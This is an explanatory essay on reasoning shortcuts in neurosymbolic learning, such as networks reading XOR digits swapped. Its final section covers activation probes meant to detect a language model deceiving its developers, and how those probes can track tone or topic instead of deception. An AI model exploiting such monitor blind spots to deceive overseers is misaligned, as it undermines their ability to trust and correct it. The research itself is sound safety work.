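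If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers are all still correct, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) reports an experiment in which 11 of 20 training runs ended with the flipped reading. Both readings fitted the data perfectly, so nothing in the data favored either one.

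This kind of shortcut has an exact definition. Write c for the true digits, β for the rule and α for the function that turns the true digits into the network's reading. The network has found a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data

although α is not the intended reading. When the network applies the same reading to each digit, there are only four possibilities:

| Reading of 0 and 1 | Answers to 0,0 / 0,1 / 1,0 / 1,1 | Fits the training data |
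|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (intended) | 0 / 1 / 1 / 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 (swapped) | 0 / 1 / 1 / 0 | Yes |
| 0 and 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | No |
| 1 and 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | No |

Here one can list and check every reading, whereas nobody can list all the rules a language model might have learned in the case of Spanish code and English prose. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for such readings as a problem with fixed constraints. It traces the shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that leave every constraint satisfied.

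Small changes to the task can remove the symmetry. With three digits, swapping all the 0s and 1s reverses the answer, since 0, 0, 0 becomes 1, 1, 1 and the XOR changes from 0 to 1. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that two examples are then enough to determine the reading, as long as the network reads each digit separately. If it can process all three together, 65,536 (4⁸) readings fit, because there are eight combinations of digits, four for each answer, and the network may read each combination as any of the four with the same answer. The paper therefore attributes part of the ambiguity to the network's design instead of the labels.

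With four digits, swapping 0s and 1s again leaves the XOR unchanged. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), all the models predicted the four-digit XOR well but identified the digits with only 50% accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign that the models have no built-in preference for the intended reading of the digits.

### Renaming or error

A defender of the swapped network could say that it has made no mistake, because it separates the two kinds of digit perfectly and always gives the right answer. It uses the output called "1" for zeros, but a developer could fix that by exchanging the two names. Nothing in training connected the output called "1" with the numeral. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that people tend to assume such a connection because symbols in an ordinary logic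 program mean what the programmer intends.

As long as people use the system only for XOR, the defender has a good case. The difference shows up when a developer reuses the same digit reader with another rule, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1:

| True digits | Swapped reading | Correct XOR | XOR from swapped reading | Correct AND | AND from swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
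| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system is now wrong whenever the digits are the same. Anyone who knows what AND means can see the error, whatever the developer intended. Unlike XOR, AND does not treat 0 and 1 alike, so it matters which of the network's outputs stands for 1.

The defender can correctly reply that swapping the names would still fix everything, so the fault lies in the mismatch between the reader and the rule. But this means the combined system does have a fault. Someone who wants to reuse the reader with other rules needs its "1" to mean the same thing as the "1" in those rules, and here it doesn't. The developer could have prevented the problem by supplying a single labelled digit, since only two readings fit the XOR data and one label is enough to choose between them. Training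 on XOR and AND together would also have worked.

Many reasoning shortcuts can't pass for renaming at all. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, discuss a task with only four kinds of training example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three readings of the digits fit:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
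| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Alternative reading | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Another alternative | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both alternatives assign the same label to two different digits. The one in the middle row maps both 2 and 4 to 3, so swapping labels afterward could not separate them. Adding 3 + 4 = 7 to the training data would rule out both alternatives, which give 5 and 3 for that sum.

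Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car's network might learn to turn on its "red light" output for either one and never use its "pedestrian" output. The car would still stop every time, but its explanation would be false when the cause was a pedestrian. If a developer then adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car could drive on with someone in the road, because the "pedestrian" output stays off.

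Ideally, a network that can't distinguish the correct reading from the alternative would split its probability between them. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* explains why a common design prevents this. For a picture of a 0 followed by a 1, the network should give 0,1 and 1,0 a probability of 50% each. Both have an XOR of 1, so the answer would still be certain. But many systems assign probabilities to each digit independently. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the XOR has only a 50% chance of being 1. To get the answers right, such a network has to be confident in one reading, so its confidence isn't evidence that the reading is the intended one.

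### Probes that may detect the topic of deception

Some researchers train probes on a language model's activations to detect when it is deceiving developers. This requires examples of honest and deceptive text, and the deceptive examples may also share a villainous character, talk of high stakes or a negative tone. A probe could learn any of these features instead of deception. The Redwood results give some reason to worry about this, because lying was among the weakest features. After being fine-tuned to distinguish emotional lies from unemotional, truthful passages, the model classified new passages by emotional tone. It confidently grouped one unemotional passage with the truthful ones, although every sentence in it was false.

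Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes on text that they considered honest even though it sounded deceptive. In some examples, the model was sarcastic or had been asked to give only wrong answers. In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, rehearsed a deceptive line as an actor, or translated one. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive. According to Gupta and colleagues, the researchers who built the probes had already acknowledged that the probes might detect topics related to deception.

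These tests cover only one of the missing combinations. The other is deceptive text that sounds ordinary, such as a false delivery date in a routine business message. Developers need both to find out whether a probe follows the topic, because a probe that flagged too much text of every kind would also fail the tests with honest examples.

Unlike the letter X, "deceptive" has a meaning before anyone collects examples. A probe that labels a translator deceptive is wrong by the ordinary meaning of the word, just as a classifier is wrong when it labels a bee a hummingbird. But "deceptive" is less precise than "hummingbird". Gupta and colleagues note that researchers use different definitions, and those based on intention are hard to apply to a language model. They suggest that a study could define deception by its effects, for instance as output that systematically makes an evaluator's judgements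 less accurate.

Whether a probe is right can depend on the definition used. Suppose a user asks a model for wrong answers only, and another program reads the replies without seeing the request. The model isn't trying to mislead the user, so under a definition based on intention, a probe that flags the replies raises a false alarm. But the replies make the other program's judgements less accurate. If the study counts that program as the evaluator, the probe is correct under a definition based on the evaluator's accuracy.
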